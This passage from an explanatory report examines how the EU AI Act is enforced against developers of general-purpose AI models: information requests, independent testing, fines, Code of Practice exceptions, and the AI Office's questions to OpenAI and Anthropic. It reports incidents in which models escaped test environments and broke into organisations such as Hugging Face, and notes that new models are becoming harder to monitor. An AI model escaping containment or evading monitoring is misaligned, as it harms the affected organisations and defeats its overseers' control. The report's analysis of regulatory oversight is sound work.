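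The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties had applied for a year when the Commission gained the power to enforce them.

### From the first question to the fine

Suppose Larkfield sells its model in Europe and the AI Office suspects that its biology test is too weak. Officials may start by discussing the matter with the company in a "structured dialogue". The Commission can then send a formal request under Article 91 of the AI Act (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*). The request can cover the records the Act requires Larkfield to keep and anything else needed to assess its compliance. An incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine, even if the model is safe.

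If the documents don't settle the question, the AI Office can test the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets it do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, so it doesn't have to wait for an accident or for the company to admit a problem. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026, and a simple majority of them can issue an alert. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes their role.

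The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that run the model, and every level of access that Larkfield gives its own employees. The Commission's decision must specify what it wants and by when. It can also make Larkfield switch off any logging that would show the company what the testers asked. This protects test questions much more simply than the enclave that AVERI and Google used, but the testers have to trust that the logs are off.

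The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them from a list drawn up after an open call, take them directly from the Scientific Panel, or hire them through public procurement. Larkfield can object that an expert isn't independent or qualified, but it can't choose a replacement, and it doesn't pay the expert. This removes the conflict of interest in Gujarat's old system. The Commission must consider whether an expert has shared owners, staff or resources with any developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically rule an expert out; if it did, the Commission might have few experienced evaluators to appoint.

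Suppose the experts find that the model can help an amateur rescue a failed experiment. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can require Larkfield to reduce the risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require Larkfield to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. Larkfield can offer its own remedy first, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding.

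To fine Larkfield, the Commission would open formal proceedings. It would send the company its preliminary findings, and Larkfield would have at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. Larkfield could see the documents that the findings mention, with other people's secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read the unredacted file, but couldn't pass those secrets on to Larkfield. If the Commission found no grounds for a fine, it would have to close the case, but could reopen it if Larkfield broke its commitments or had supplied misleading information.

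The Commission can keep a model off the market before proceedings begin if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the company has broken the Act.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently (European Commission's *Article 101*). If T is turnover, the limit is

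the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million. If Larkfield's turnover is €3 billion, it could be fined up to €90 million. If it gained €5 million by cutting its tests short, much as in the Illinois example, and the Commission imposed the maximum fine, it would lose money on average once the chance of a fine exceeded 5/90, or about 6 per cent.

The maximum fine is much less of a threat to Quillon. With a turnover of perhaps €10 million, it risks a fine of €15 million, roughly 0.1% of what it has spent on AI. A ban on selling its model would hurt it more, at least once it had customers.

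The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time a case spends in court.

### What the Code of Practice asks of outside evaluators

The expectation that developers hire outside evaluators comes from the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Act itself doesn't require every developer to hire one. Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can use it to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and a company that doesn't sign has to show this in another way.

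Signatories agree that qualified, independent outsiders will evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. The code allows two exceptions:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" on that risk than a reference model whose safety the company has already established.
2. The company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and couldn't find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

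The first exception depends heavily on the company's own tests, because the company has to show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. If Larkfield compares the two models on its textbook questions, a new model that excels at troubleshooting could qualify, and no outsider would test it for the ability that makes it dangerous. The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it rewards a company that doesn't look hard for one.

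The company chooses the evaluator. The evaluator must be an expert in the risk, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. The company must provide adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the test questions and answers without permission. It sends the AI Office a report on the model that includes the evaluators' findings, as far as confidentiality allows, and justifies its choice of evaluator. If no outside evaluator tested the model, the company has to explain which exception applied. After release, it should give outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

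The AI Office can see who tested a model and ask why someone else didn't. This arrangement is better than an ordinary private contract, but the developer still has more control over the choice of tester than it would in an evaluation that the Commission ordered.

When the Act's duties began in August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most developers of the most advanced models are signatories.

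### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, described the Office's earlier supervision as very cooperative. The Office has also set up a channel for whistleblowers, who could tell officials what a company has left out of its answers.

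Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't escape. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests had made this a practical question.

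Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but that officials found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

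Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, neither company faced formal proceedings or had been found to have broken the law.

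On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission sent both companies compulsory demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarised by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it therefore "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. He said legislators had never imagined agents escaping from tests, and he thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an escaped agent into service.

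An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that this changes if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in Europe. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison supports having a law that covers escapes, but it doesn't show that the Act covers them. Developers' duties under the Act depend mainly on whether a model is on the European market, not on where the damage occurs. The Act does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, not accidental escapes.

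The Commission has a better argument about models already on sale, because their developers must reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was already available to the public, so OpenAI's duties for that model had begun before the test. Bloomberg's sources suggested a similar approach, treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

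The argument is weaker for the other model. Andrš (2026) pointed out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Anthropic's case may depend on whether any of the organisations its models hacked was in the EU, which the Commission was still trying to establish. Both companies could also argue that the incidents happened before the Commission's powers took effect, although the duties were already in force.

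Some exemption for testing is necessary, because developers might test less if they feared a fine for every bad result. But the worst accidents of 2026 happened during tests. If the courts accept Scannell's reading, the EU's inspectors would have to wait until testing was over, and would miss a chance to prevent such accidents.

### Models that stay inside a company

The Commission can regulate an American company that puts a model on the European market. Its power over a model that the company uses only in its own offices in California is less clear. According to *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide from the law firm Weil, such a model is generally outside the Act unless it is essential for providing a product or service, or affects people's rights.

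Those exceptions could be large. The Commission could argue that an internal model such as Anthropic's "Model 2", which the company's staff used heavily for coding, is essential to the products Anthropic sells in Europe. Anthropic could reply that its staff would manage with an older model.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal models, then tests them against the exemptions. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which has a clear interest in a broad reading because it wants outside evaluators inside AI companies. Andrš also argues that companies can't assume a model is out of scope because they never release it. No court has decided whether the Act covers internal models.

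It will matter more if companies keep their strongest models for internal use, as some of their staff have discussed. The Commission could still pressure a company that sells weaker models in Europe, because it can fine the company a share of its worldwide turnover. It would have little power over a company that sells nothing there.

### Staff, speed and politics

The AI Office has more than 140 employees. Just over 40 work in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The unit is large enough to ask good questions but small for inspecting every leading developer, given that METR has six people at Anthropic alone. The Commission can add outside experts, but there are few of them, and other organizations want them too.

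The inspection rules also focus on the model. Article 92 and the procedural rules give officials access to code, weights and computers, but neither mentions interviewing staff, which Chiodo considered the most important part of an audit. Officials can send a company written questions, but its lawyers will probably help write the answers.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several research and advocacy groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check, for example, how much computing power a company has used and whether its test results are accurate. They also urged the Commission to use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market. By early December, the Commission had used very few of these powers on OpenAI and Anthropic.

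The Commission has been slow for such a fast-moving field. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and more than four months later the Commission was still reading the company's replies. Both companies had released new models by then. Some delay is necessary to let a company defend itself, and a court might overturn a hasty decision. The emergency power is the best way to deal with a model that is dangerous now, but officials would first have to know about the danger.

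Politics could slow things further. Both companies are American, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology firms. The White House reportedly asked companies to keep new models from Britain's AISI. If it made the same request about the EU, the Commission could insist on access, but it might then have to fine an American company for doing what its own government had asked.

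The pressure may have eased since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported that EU leaders saw the result as a chance to revive talks on a global AI agreement. But such talks could also give the Commission a reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

Outsiders may not learn much from an inspection even if it goes well. The procedural rules contain long provisions protecting business secrets but don't require the Commission to publish an evaluation. METR has no power over Anthropic, but it could tell the public that it disagreed with the company. The Commission, by contrast, could order a developer to change a model and publish only a brief account of its experts' findings.
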